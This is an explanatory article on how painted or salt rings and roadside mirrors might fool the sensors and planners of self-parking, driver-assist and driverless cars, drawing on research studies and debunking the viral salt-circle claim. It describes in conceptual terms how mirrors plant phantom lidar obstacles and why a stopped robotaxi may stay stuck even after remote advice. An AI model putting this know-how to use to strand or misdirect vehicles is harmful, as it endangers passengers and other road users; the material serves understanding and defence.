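# Painted circles, mirrors and other cheap physical tricks against self-parking, driver-assist and driverless cars

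## How automated cars sense the ground and decide where to go

Automated cars steer and brake according to what their sensors measure. Two cheap tricks are meant to corrupt those measurements or the conclusions software draws from them. One is a ring of road paint whose lines a car inside is not allowed to cross. The other is a mirror, lying on the road or standing beside it, that deflects a car's laser pulses. Paint costs little, and *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) puts the materials for a roadside mirror at tens of dollars. Neither trick needs access to the car's electronics. Whether such a trick can stop a car depends a good deal on the car, because "automated" covers both vehicles with an attentive driver at the wheel and vehicles with nobody in them.

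### Who is driving, and who can take over

Driver assistance means features that steer, brake or keep the car in its lane while a human driver remains responsible. Self-parking finds a parking space and steers the car into it, with or without someone in the driver's seat. A driverless car drives with no human driver on board, and a robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers.

Engineers and regulators use a finer scale of six levels, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that the human drives and watches the road at Levels 0, 1 and 2. Level 0 offers only warnings and momentary emergency interventions, Level 1 adds continuous help with either speed or steering, and Level 2 helps with both.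 At Level 3 the system drives, but a human must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and Level 5 removes that limit. Crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking are not part of the scale, and a car at any level may have them. So even a car driven by a human may brake by itself for a phantom obstacle, an object that the software registers where nothing stands.

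With driver assistance, a driver who is paying attention can correct a software error by steering, braking or accelerating. NHTSA tells buyers that every car on sale in the United States needs an attentive driver at all times. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the best-known system whose name implies more automation than its category does. *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026) puts the number of paying FSD customers at about 1.7 million. Tesla classes the version it released in China in December 2026 as Level 2, and the Dutch vehicle authority holds that the driver stays responsible. Yet Tesla also offers rides without a supervising driver in Austin, and its head of AI software expects the first customer-owned cars to join the robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027. A report that "a Tesla" stopped for some odd object is therefore hard to interpret without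 knowing whether anyone was driving.

A person is usually nearby when a car parks itself. *Computer Vision in Automated Parking Systems* (Heimberger, Horgan and colleagues, 2021), written by engineers at the parts supplier Valeo, describes Level 2 or 3 systems, in which the driver starts the manoeuvre and the car then moves slowly through a confined space. Low speed gives the software more time for each decision and makes a serious crash unlikely. If the car won't proceed, the driver can finish parking by hand. If the driver's seat is empty, the person who started the manoeuvre can usually cancel it from outside, or walk over and get in.

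A driverless car has nobody on board to overrule it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran roughly 4,000 of them in October 2026, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). When the software cannot decide what to do, it can request advice from a remote agent, which it may reject, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. These agents do not steer the cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped car.

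Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 inquiry into seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that remote staff generally advise the car rather than drive it, but that Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Several companies design their cars to pull over if the data link fails. A false reading that makes a supervised car hesitate briefly can therefore leave a driverless car stopped until someone helps it, remotely or in person.

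### What each sensor measures

Cameras capture colour and pattern, so software relies on them to detect traffic lights, signs and most painted lines. A single image doesn't record distance, so the software has to infer it. Parking systems typically use four cameras with very wide lenses to cover the area close around the car. Heimberger and colleagues point out that these lenses bend straight lines, which the software must allow for when it looks for the edges of a parking bay. Darkness, rain and fog reduce the cameras' accuracy and range.

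Ultrasonic sensors, radar and lidar work differently: each sends out a signal of its own and listens for the echo. A lidar, and an ultrasonic sensor too, gets distance from the time of flight,

d = ct/2,

where d is the distance to the surface, c the speed of the signal and t the time between sending and receiving. The division by two accounts for the signal covering the distance twice, out and back. An ultrasonic sensor uses sound, at about 340 metres per second, so the echo from a wall one metre away takes about six thousandths of a second. A laser pulse makes the same trip in about seven billionths.

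Ultrasonic sensors sit in the bumpers and work only at short range. They measure the distance to an object but provide little information about what it is. The first self-parking systems relied on these sensors or on radar, and manufacturers added cameras later. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it works in darkness and bad weather. The imaging radar in Waymo's sixth-generation system also tracks the size of objects (Waymo, 2026).

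Lidar sends out laser pulses in many directions and records each echo as a point with a three-dimensional position and a signal strength. The points from one scan form a point cloud. Maximum range varies by model. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues used four sensors with maximum ranges between 50 and 200 metres.

How much lidar light returns to the car depends on the surface it hits. Rough asphalt or cloth scatters light in many directions, so some of it returns to the sensor from almost any angle. A smooth surface reflects the beam like a mirror (specular reflection), in a single direction that seldom leads back to the car. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) lists glass windows, wet roads and glossy bodywork as everyday examples, so lidar engineers have to deal with the problem even when no one is trying to fool the car.

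Kobayashi and colleagues give three causes for an empty patch in a point cloud: a nearer object blocks the view, the surface is too far away, or the material absorbs the pulse, lets it through or deflects it. The point cloud does not record which cause applies.

Driverless cars carry several types of sensor so that one can compensate for another. Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for its sixth-generation system, with overlapping views reaching up to 500 metres. The company has since reworked its lidar to avoid distorted point clouds near highly reflective signs, a problem related but not identical to the mirror trick. Which tricks can work depends on the sensors a car has. Mirrors can corrupt lidar point clouds only on cars that have lidar. Road paint has to work mainly through the cameras, because it has almost no height for radar and ultrasonic sensors to measure.

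### From a laser pulse to the brakes

As the baseline for their mirror experiments, Yahia and colleagues recorded a traffic cone four metres ahead of a car, using a roof-mounted lidar that completes ten scans a second. A pulse takes about 27 billionths of a second to travel the eight metres to the cone and back. The sensor calculates the cone's distance from that time and stores a point four metres away in the direction it fired the pulse. Neighbouring pulses also hit the cone, producing a compact cluster of points.

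A software routine then labels returns that form a continuous low surface as drivable ground. Two other routines process the cluster, which stands above that surface. The first fills in an occupancy grid, a map of the area around the car that marks each cell as free, occupied or unknown. It marks the cone's cell as occupied, just as it would for a child or a cardboard box. The second is an object detector, a program trained on labelled examples, which draws a box around the cluster and assigns it a class and a degree of confidence. Autoware, the open-source driving software on the researchers' car, treats an object as an obstacle even when the detector can only label it "unknown".

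The grid and the list of objects go to the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. If the cone blocks the intended path, the planner can search for a way round it, slow the car or stop. If it finds no path that it classifies as safe or permitted, it triggers a fallback stop. A controller converts the chosen path and speed into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The planner works from the grid and the object list, not directly from the street, so errors in the sensor readings can affect its decisions. Bouferroum and colleagues write that driving software on real vehicles treats lidar points as ground truth and brakes for any obstacle they place in the planned path. A mirror causes the lidar to record a point in the wrong place, and the car can then stop for nothing even if every later stage works as designed. With paint, the camera correctly records a line that is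 on the ground, so any mistake lies in the rule the software applies to it.

Sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one picture, makes cars harder to trick. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a component that merges camera, lidar and radar data over time into objects and their meaning. A phantom that only the lidar registers would conflict with the camera image of an empty street, but fusion alone does not determine how the car should respond. Braking is the cautious choice when one sensor reports an obstacle and another does not, so a phantom obstacle could still trigger it.

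Waymo's cars also carry a slower vision-language model, a program that interprets images using general knowledge. Waymo uses it for hints about rare scenes but considers it too slow for real-time control (Waymo, 2026). Such a model might well recognise a ring of paint in a car park as a prank. It would help less with an obstacle that appears suddenly a few metres ahead, because the fast component has to act first.

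### Tricks that emit nothing

A passive physical trick is an object or mark left in the surroundings that emits no signal and requires no access to the car. Whoever sets it up does so before the car arrives and has no control over the car's speed or route afterwards. Most earlier research on fooling lidar instead involved firing forged laser pulses at the sensor. That requires precise timing, and newer lidars vary their pulses in ways that make forging them impractical. A mirror avoids this protection because it reflects the sensor's own pulses.

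"Passive" describes the object on the road, and the researchers differ on how much the person using it has to know. Yahia and colleagues assume only a general familiarity with lidar and where cars carry it. Kobayashi and colleagues also assume knowledge of the target lidar's specifications and access to a detection program similar to the one in the car. These added assumptions make a trick look more effective in the laboratory than it would be if a passer-by tried it.

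A trick of this kind can have two results. The car may stop for nothing, which blocks traffic and invites a collision from behind, or it may fail to stop for something that is really there. A car that follows a false lane line out of its lane belongs with the second error, since it carries on along a path that its software should have refused. Both results depend on assumptions that hold almost everywhere and that designers therefore have good reason to make:

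- Markings are on the road because a road authority put them there.
- The ground is flat, so a mark's position in the camera image shows how far away it is.
- A laser pulse returns by the path it left on, so whatever reflected it lies straight along the beam.
- A patch with no returns is hidden behind something.

### Four kinds of evidence

Artworks and viral claims are the most widely shared evidence and the weakest. The standard example is the artist James Bridle's circle of salt around a car, but Bridle says in VICE's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars* that the car pictured was not self-driving. An image like that can suggest a mechanism, but nobody has tested it.

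Laboratory and simulator experiments test a trick's mechanism on equipment that the researchers control. Researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of frames or trials in which the trick produced the intended error. This rate can mislead because the error may be only a false box from an object detector, with no planner, second sensor or brakes involved. Tests on research cars also belong in this group. Yahia and colleagues drove a Kia Soul fitted with a lidar and running Autoware at 8 kilometres an hour in a car park. The car physically stopped, but the public cannot buy or hail a car with this setup.

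Tests on cars people can buy or ride in are better evidence of whether a trick works in practice, because they include whatever safeguards the manufacturer built in. Each result applies only to one model and one version of its software. Manufacturers such as Tesla update that software over the air, so a filmed failure may be out of date within months.

Incidents on public roads show how automated cars behave in ordinary traffic, but their causes are rarely clear. A car that stops beside a mirror may have stopped for a pedestrian, and the operator holds the logs needed to find out. Operators share little of this data. All seven companies questioned by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars, so outsiders cannot work out how often driverless cars get stuck, or how often pranks are the cause.

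## The painted circle that is said to trap a self-driving car

The painted circle began as an artwork made of table salt. On 14 March 2017 James Bridle, who was living in Greece, laid two rings of salt, a solid one inside a dashed one, near Mount Parnassus and filmed a car inside them. Bridle (2017) lists the event in *Autonomous Trap 001* as the "performance of a salt circle trap". The salt ran out partway through, and Bridle told VICE about driving to the nearest village to buy a few more kilos.

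### An ordinary car with cameras

A person was driving the car in the video, which enters the rings and then barely moves, as if trapped. "The car in the video is not autonomous," Bridle said in We Make Money Not Art's *Interview with James Bridle about human deskilling and machine understanding*.

The car was a regular one that Bridle was using to collect data. *Failing to Distinguish between a Tractor Trailer and the Bright White Sky* (Bridle, 2019) describes the equipment: several cheap webcams, a homemade motion sensor on the steering wheel, and a laptop on the passenger seat that recorded the car's location, speed, steering angle and view of the road. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, learned from these recordings which speed and steering angle go with which kind of road. By Bridle's account, the software could keep to its lane and react to other vehicles and turnings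 in a very limited way, but it did not operate the car. Bridle called the system "entirely in software" and said the mechanical side might come later.

The video would have been a poor test even if the software had been connected to the steering. A program that learns by copying a driver has no written list of traffic rules, so it would stay behind a solid line only if its recordings contained enough examples of a driver doing so. Bridle saw the same uncertainty in commercial cars. Bridle told We Make Money Not Art that any machine trained to obey the rules of the road ought to obey the trap, but that it was "an open question" whether the training data for new vehicles included such rules.

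### Two readings of the same lines

Bridle called the pattern a "No Entry glyph". On this reading, the two lines together act as a sign, and the car faces that sign whichever way it turns inside the ring. Science Gallery London's *Autonomous Trap 001* also explains the work as a no-entry pattern that points inwards.

Journalists mostly preferred another explanation, that a driver may cross the line from only one side. VICE wrote that the dashes on the outside mean the car may enter and the solid line on the inside means it may not leave. Hunter-Hart, in *This Artist Explains How to “Trap” a Self-Driving Car With Witchcraft*, compared the rings to the lines that show where drivers may change lanes.

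The journalists' version corresponds to a real traffic rule. The Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, reproduced in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag inzake verkeerstekens* (1968), requires drivers to follow only the line on their own side where a solid line runs beside a broken one. British government guidance, *Road markings* (2023), has the same rule for double white lines.

Under both readings a car may enter the circle but not leave it, and Bridle's 2019 essay combines them, so that the lines mean right of way from outside and no entry from inside. The journalists' rule requires the software to detect lane lines, tell solid from dashed and work out which is nearer, whereas Bridle's requires it to recognise the pair of lines as a sign, which a program built to find lane edges may be unable to do.

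### From artwork to "fun fact"

Some early coverage described the work accurately. TechCrunch called it performance art on 17 March 2017, three days after the event, and Hunter-Hart wrote that the magic circle "isn't actually real". Other early accounts were less precise. Laughing Squid's *Artist Uses Solid and Dotted Circles of Salt*, also from March 2017, called the piece an experiment that had confused a self-driving car. Nome Gallery, which showed the video in Berlin that spring, wrote that "a self-driving car is trapped by a salt circle". That is a fair summary of what the video depicts, but someone who has not read the interviews could easily take it for a test result.

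Retellings also overstated what the car could do. *Cover’s comment*, a note in the journal Tecnoscienza, says that Bridle turned it into a self-driving car. TwistedSifter's *Can A Simple Circle Of Salt Throw Off A Self-Driving Car?* (2022) went further, saying Bridle had shown how the rings could make such a car shut down completely.

The most widely spread version was a tweet from December 2021, which presented the photograph with the "fun fact" that a ring of salt makes a self-driving car see no-entry markings and sit there "like an idiot". A Reddit post made the same claim that month, with a label warning that it had no proof or source. In July 2022 the Facebook page of DIYauto.com shared the tweet, and that post got nearly 100,000 shares.

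The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction traced the photograph back to Bridle. It found nothing on the artist's own website to suggest that a real self-driving car had taken part, and it quoted the VICE interview, in which Bridle said that none had. It also pointed out that flour or another powder could imitate road markings just as well as salt. Truth or Fiction checked the story but did not test the trap, so its findings don't show whether a ring could hold a car that really drives itself.

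### Musk's reply and the missing test

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had already addressed that question in a Twitter reply dated 18 September 2021, about three months before the "fun fact" tweet. TwistedSifter reproduces the reply, in which he wrote that the ring "probably will trap a Tesla with the production Autopilot build" but would not work on FSD. He added that a ring of traffic cones would stop FSD. Autopilot is Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, and the "production build" was the version ordinary customers had.

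Musk had access to people who knew how the software handled road markings, so his guess deserves more weight than a stranger's, but he wrote "probably" and mentioned no trial. Screen Rant reported the reply as an explanation of how to stop a Tesla from outside and called a carefully painted line "a known trick", but it didn't name a test either. Musk's remark also concerns software from 2021, so it is weak evidence about a Tesla in 2026.

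The cones work differently because they are solid objects that the car must not hit. They block its path however the software interprets road markings.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the ring on a production car or a robotaxi. That does not show that the trap fails, and the fame of the photograph does not show that it works. It is possible, however, to set out what a car's software would have to do for the trap to succeed:

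- register the ring as a road marking that restricts movement;
- distinguish the solid line from the dashed one and put them in the right order;
- apply the crossing rule at that spot, which may be a car park;
- treat the rule as absolute;
- proceed without a map, a driver or a remote helper that overrules it.

All of these have to hold at the same time. If any one of them fails, the car can leave.

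### Whether a ring looks like a lane

A camera can easily pick up fresh white salt on dark asphalt, but the software may not class it as a lane line, because some lane detectors have strong built-in expectations about what lane lines look like. Sato and Chen, in *WIP* (2022), sort the detectors of the time into four types.

One type of lane detector searches each row of the camera image for a single point where a given lane line passes. This is fast, but it assumes that lane lines run in the direction of travel and do not curve too strongly, and a ring violates both assumptions. From inside the ring, the painted line appears as an arch in the car's camera image. The sides of the arch rise from the bottom of the image and might pass for the two edges of a lane, but the top runs across the car's path and fills a long stretch of a few rows. A detector that allows one point per row for each line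 cannot represent that stretch. It might report two lane edges that bend towards each other, or nothing at all, but it would not report a closed boundary.

Two other types of detector also favour ordinary lanes. Anchor-based detectors start from straight candidate lines and shift them sideways to fit the image. Curve-fitting detectors describe each line with a simple curve, and Sato and Chen note that they are biased towards straight lines because most lines in their training data are straight. OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, used curve fitting.

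The fourth type, segmentation, makes no such assumption at first. It classifies each pixel as part of a lane line or not, so it could in principle mark the whole ring. But a later step has to turn the marked pixels into lines, and that step can reintroduce assumptions about shape. Researchers who reverse-engineered a Tesla Model S concluded that the car used segmentation.

Sato and Chen tested straight lines drawn on the road but not rings. Such lines can steer some lane-centring systems off course, which is a different failure from refusing to move. Their survey therefore gives a reason to doubt that every car would detect a ring as a lane marking, but it can't show how any particular car would respond. It dates from 2022, and manufacturers may have changed their methods since.

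A segmentation program that classifies each pixel as lane line or not does not determine whether the line is solid or dashed. Another part of the software has to do that, and for the trap to work, it must also recognize that the solid line is on the car's side. If the software merges the two rings into one thick line, or mistakes gaps in unevenly poured salt for dashes, the one-way rule no longer applies.

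### Whether the rule applies there

Even if a car detects both rings perfectly, they may forbid nothing. The Vienna Convention's rule about a solid line beside a broken one applies to lengthwise markings, the kind that separate lanes or directions of traffic. A solid line across a lane instead shows where drivers must stop, for instance at a stop sign, and a broken one shows where they must give way.

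The part of the ring directly in front of the car runs across its path, so software that follows the treaty's categories could treat the inner ring as a stop line and the outer one as a give-way line. The car would then stop, check for traffic and drive out. If the software instead treated that stretch as a lengthwise marking, the ring would be a permanent barrier.

Bridle's no-entry reading has weaker support in these texts. The treaty bars vehicles from an area surrounded by a solid line only if oblique stripes fill it, and the ban applies only to entering. In the British guidance, the marking that vehicles must not pass consists of words and may accompany an upright no-entry sign.

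The car's location also matters. VICE puts it in a car park, while the interviewer for We Make Money Not Art puts it on a road leading to the mountain. Cars in a car park routinely cross solid lines to get in and out of bays, and the treaty's rule on lengthwise markings does not cover the lines that mark out roadside parking spaces. A car that refused to cross any solid line would have trouble parking, so designers have a practical reason to relax the rule where cars park, although no published account shows how a given manufacturer does so.

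A human driver would probably dismiss the ring because no road authority would put one there. Its material is a weaker clue, because the treaty allows authorities to apply markings by any method as effective as paint and prescribes white or yellow for most of them. White salt meets the colour requirement, so a camera-based system would have to distinguish the ring from real markings by its shape and setting.

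### An absolute rule and a rule with a price

If the software classifies the ring as a solid line it should not cross, the car's response depends on how the designers wrote that rule into the planner. They can make it a hard constraint, which rules out every path that crosses the line. Or they can assign a penalty to crossing, which the planner weighs against other penalties, such as one for delay.

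In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter in the book *Autonomes Fahren*, Gerdes and Thornton apply this distinction to a car that finds an obstacle in its lane. They show that a car with hard constraints on the road boundaries brakes and stays in the blocked lane. If designers treat the boundaries as costs instead, they can assign a low cost to crossing where overtaking is legal and still forbid any manoeuvre that would lead to a collision. Thornton, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, told New Atlas that if the planner treats a double line in the middle of the road as a strict constraint, the car has to come to a complete stop.

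A small calculation shows what this means for the ring. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any manufacturer. Say that crossing a solid line costs 50 points and waiting costs 1 point per second. If the planner keeps a running total, the cost of waiting after t seconds is

W(t) = 1 × t,

and the car crosses once W(t) exceeds 50, so it leaves after about 50 seconds. If crossing costs 500 points, the car leaves after a little over eight minutes. If the rule forbids crossing outright, the cost is in effect infinite. No amount of waiting can exceed it, and the car never leaves.

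If the planner keeps no running total of past delay and compares only the next ten seconds of each option, waiting adds 10 penalty points at every comparison and crossing adds 50. The car then stays put indefinitely, even though no rule forbids it to leave. If the planner compares the next two minutes instead, waiting adds 120 points and crossing still adds 50, so the car crosses at once. A penalty for crossing therefore lets the car leave only if the calculation also includes enough of the delay.

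Engineers often use a compromise called a soft constraint. The planner follows the rule whenever it can find a plan that does so, and otherwise can break it at a heavy penalty. This helps a car that would otherwise hit something, but it might not free a car inside the ring, because standing still is a plan that breaks no rule. For a soft constraint to release the car, its designers would also have to count a long standstill as a failure.

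There is a serious argument for keeping the rule strict. Gerdes told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that an automated car should break a traffic law only when necessary to avoid a collision. This principle would let a car cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if nothing is coming the other way, but not leave an empty ring of salt, since nobody is in danger. But he says the industry does not fully accept the principle, and some developers want cars to drive as people do.

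Human traffic rules are also less rigid than the trap requires. The British guidance lets drivers cross a solid white line to get past a stationary vehicle that blocks the lane, to turn into or out of a property, or to overtake a cyclist, horse or road works vehicle moving at 10 miles per hour or less. A planner that included these exceptions could legally pass many real obstructions, but it would still need a reason to apply one to a ring on open ground.

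### Who or what could overrule the ring

A car with a detailed map of the area could detect that the ring is not on the map. But software cannot safely ignore every unmapped line, because road works add new ones. Under the Vienna Convention, temporary markings take precedence over permanent ones and must be a different colour. Where the permanent lines are white, software that checks the colour should not mistake white salt for a temporary marking.

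TechCrunch wrote in 2017 that the circle would trap a car with driver assistance only until the person in the driver's seat took over and "hit the gas".

A driverless car has no human driver to take over, and remote advice does not always work at the first attempt. Attack of the Fanboy's *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot* (2026) relays a passenger's account of an incident without paint or salt, in which the robotaxi stopped sideways across a road near some hanging chains and a remote helper said the car was "not taking my suggestion".

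## Why a confused car stops and stays stopped

A painted ring and a mirror disturb different parts of an automated car, but tricks meant to immobilise the car all rely on it making a fallback stop and not starting again.

### From a doubtful reading to a standstill

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes three layers of planning software. Route planning picks the streets to the destination. Behavioural planning makes decisions such as cruising, stopping or changing lane, and local planning turns each decision into an exact path.

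Once the occupancy grid marks a cell in the car's lane as occupied, the planner discards every candidate path that runs through the cell or too close to it. A cell with no sensor readings is harder to handle because it is unknown. A car that treats unknown cells as free may drive into something it cannot detect, but one that treats them as occupied has to stop for every blind patch behind a parked van. Designers can also let the car creep forward until its sensors reach into the patch, but that helps only if they then get readings from it.

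The planner also discards any path that breaks a rule it treats as absolute. The salt circle would have to work through such a rule. If other paths remain, the car takes one, and a bystander may notice nothing. If none remains, the car makes a fallback stop. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state in which a crash is unlikely.

A confused car can sometimes move to a safer place before stopping. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that if remote staff don't answer a driverless truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A car whose sensors show obstacles on all sides can't do this, so it stops where it is.

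After a car stops, its sensors keep scanning and its planner runs again on each new scan. A car that stopped for a pedestrian leaves once the pedestrian has gone. If the cause is a mark or an object that never moves, each scan gives the planner nearly the same input, so it keeps the car stopped. A stationary car also can't view the scene from another angle, as human drivers often do to work out what an odd shape is. Designers can add a time limit after which the software tries something else, or have the car ask for help.

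### Two sensors and the price of caution

How easily a car reaches that point depends partly on how it combines its sensors. Suppose that each of two sensors misses 1% of real obstacles and reports an obstacle in 1% of cases where the road is clear, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the rates are

false stops: 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%,

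misses: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%.

If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, it almost never stops when nothing is there, but it fails to brake for about one real obstacle in fifty.

Adding a third sensor and taking a majority vote lowers both figures to about 0.03%. This is one reason to fit a robotaxi with cameras, lidar and radar, but the calculation assumes that all three detect every kind of object equally well, and they do not.

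All of these figures depend on the errors being independent and random. A trick aimed at one sensor makes that sensor wrong every time, so its 1% becomes 100%:

| The car brakes when | False stops, no trick | Misses, no trick | False stops when a trick plants a phantom in one sensor | Misses when a trick hides a real obstacle from one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either of two sensors reports an obstacle | 1.99% | 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
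| both of two sensors report it | 0.01% | 1.99% | 1% | 100% |
| at least two of three report it | 0.03% | 0.03% | 1.99% | 1.99% |

Under the cautious rule, a phantom obstacle can therefore stop the car and keep it stopped. A rule that requires the sensors to agree resists phantoms, but a trick that hides a real object from one sensor then prevents the car from braking for it.

Checking over time doesn't solve this either. If the software waits for three alarms in a row and false alarms are independent, the 1.99% chance of a false alarm falls to about eight in a million. But a mirror is still there at the next scan, so the false alarms it causes aren't independent. In every successful mirror attack that Yahia and colleagues carried out with the planner running, the phantom obstacle lasted long enough for Autoware to start its obstacle-stop procedure.

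A specially shaped traffic cone fooled camera and lidar detectors at once in research cited by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Natural Adversaries*. They conclude that using several kinds of sensor makes a car more reliable but does not guarantee that it will resist deception.

Designers have a strong reason to accept false stops all the same. Let p be the probability that an obstacle is real, C the cost of hitting it and S the cost of stopping for nothing. Braking is the better choice when

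p × C > (1 − p) × S.

Suppose a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. The car should then brake whenever p exceeds about 0.1%. Wan and colleagues expected commercial planners to be similarly cautious, because a single fatal crash can bring lawsuits and halt a company's operations. The calculation leaves out the chance that a needless stop causes a crash, which is small in a car park and much larger on a motorway exit.

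### Harmless objects that stopped open-source planners

Better sensors would not remove every needless stop. Wan and colleagues gave planners the true position and size of every object nearby, so any mistake had to come from the planning code. They searched for scenes in which an object off the road, or a road user behaving normally, made the planner give up a safe manoeuvre.

The search needed a definition of "needless" that a computer could check. For each driving situation the researchers wrote a rule of the form

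safe to drive → do not stop,

and spelled out what "safe" required, for instance that every stationary object lay outside the lane. Their program, PlanFuzz, adds random objects to a simulated scene, shifts any that violate those requirements to the nearest position that meets them, and runs the planner. It measures how close the code came to the branch that orders a stop. The scenes that came closest supply the starting points for the next round, and the program keeps altering them until one triggers the stop.

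The researchers tried PlanFuzz on two versions of Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and on one version of Autoware. PlanFuzz found nine flaws, in 46 seconds on average. A general-purpose bug-finding tool found none of them in 24-hour runs. Seven of the nine could stop a car permanently. Another could keep it from changing lanes, so that it might never reach its destination, and the last could cause an emergency stop.

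Several of the flaws came from safety margins. Both programs keep a set distance from objects beside the lane, and they treat the lane as blocked if

g − 2b < w,

where g is the gap between the objects on either side, b the margin and w the width of the car. In a narrow lane this can be true even though both objects stand outside the lane lines and the car would fit. Each part of the rule is sensible, since a car should not brush past things, but the margin was large enough to close an empty lane.

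Another flaw affected Apollo at junctions where every driver has a stop sign. Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived before it and waits for them to leave. It checked an area extending so far from the road that it also listed parked bicycles, and then waited for them. Apollo had time limits meant to end such waits, but they didn't work in the researchers' test scene.

To test whether a whole car would stop, the researchers ran the complete Autoware driving software in a simulator. The simulated car halted about ten metres before a pair of roadside cardboard boxes and was still there about half an hour later, and nothing in the code would have made it move again. The researchers also drove a Lincoln fitted with lidar past a box and a bin in a car park, with a human at the wheel for safety, and fed the recorded data to Autoware. The planner produced a stop decision in every frame.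 This confirms the flaw with real sensor data, but the software was not controlling the car.

Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming error. The other eight came from deliberately cautious settings or logic, and they are hard to fix because a smaller safety margin may allow a collision. Wan and colleagues suggested making the margin depend on speed, so that a slow car could pass closer to an object.

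The study tested open-source software from 2022 and earlier, so as a test of particular software it is now mostly of historical interest. Its search also used the source code, which a passer-by who wanted to stop a robotaxi would not have. Its lasting contribution was to show that correct sensing and cautious planning can together make a car stop and stay stopped.

Sun and colleagues later relaxed some of these conditions. They did not read the planner's code and observed only what the software detected and how the car moved. In a simulator, they placed bins, benches, trees and similar objects according to real guidelines for street furniture, and found arrangements that made Apollo break 15 of 24 traffic laws. In most cases the car hesitated or failed to proceed. But in one case an ordinary group of bins overloaded the detection software and Apollo mistook a red light for green, so this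 kind of clutter can also make a car proceed when it should stop.

In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a pattern on another vehicle makes the automated car's software miscalculate that vehicle's position. The error grows from one frame to the next, so the vehicle seems to drift towards the automated car. In one example the error rose from 0.42 to 1.16 metres over three frames, and the planner gave up overtaking. In another it braked hard. Both responses would have been reasonable if the vehicle had really been drifting.

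### What remote staff can do about it

When waiting doesn't help, a driverless car can contact remote staff. Seven companies described these staff in replies to Senator Edward J. Markey in February and March 2026. According to Motional's letter, which explains the process most clearly, a car that meets an unusual situation stops safely and sends the remote centre a description of the scene and a proposed plan. An agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. The car checks its surroundings again before it moves, and if it detects an object in the planned path, it will not proceed, whatever the agent suggests. If nothing works, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

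That last check could limit which tricks an agent can undo. An agent who looks at the camera image could confirm that a ring of salt means nothing, and a car that stopped because it was unsure about the marking might then leave. But a phantom obstacle from a mirror would still be in the lidar data when the car checked again. By Motional's description, the car would refuse to drive through it, even if the agent could plainly see an empty road. No company appears to have published a test of such a case.

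Most of the other companies describe similar limits. May Mobility's staff can suggest or approve driving choices outside the car's pre-approved behaviour, but they have no access to the steering or brakes. Zoox's staff can propose a path, and Nuro's software overrides advice that could create a risk. Aurora's trucks accept only information and advice.

According to Waymo's letter, the company's agents usually answer within seconds, and the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone replies. If a car has stopped in a lane of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can use a tool to prompt it to roll forward a short distance at 2 miles per hour to reach the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

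Tesla gives its staff more power. They can move a car a short way forwards or backwards, change its destination and restart its systems. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a stationary car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, if its software grants them access. This is meant to save Tesla from waiting for an employee or the emergency services to come and move the car.

Letting a remote operator drive the car directly could free one that doesn't act on advice, but it makes connection delays more dangerous. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels more than a metre in 250 milliseconds, before the operator has reacted.

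In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman rejects the industry's distinction between advising and driving. He writes that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that the important question is whether the car and its remote helper are safe together. The distinction still matters in practice for a stranded car, because an agent who can only advise cannot move it unless the software accepts the advice, and the software may be keeping it stopped.

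Cars can need less remote help as their software improves. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, which it credits to better lane changing and avoidance. This drop is encouraging because passive tricks rely on such obstacles. But these percentages are shares of all interactions, so without the totals they don't show how often Motional's cars still get stuck.

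### Robotaxis that got stuck without a trick

Passengers have filmed robotaxis stuck in ordinary places, with no sign that anyone had trapped them on purpose. The videos show what happens after the software can't find a way to proceed, but rarely why it couldn't.

In Venice, California, a Waymo drove into a post office car park, where a locked gate blocked its way out. The Daily Dot's *Waymo autonomous taxi gets trapped in a parking lot* describes a video by the passenger, software engineer Kevin Chen. The car looped round five times while a supervisor warned Chen that postal vehicles were about to arrive. Remote staff tried and failed to get it out the way it had come in, and Waymo sent an employee who drove it out. The video shows the loops and the rescue, but the article includes no explanation from Waymo.

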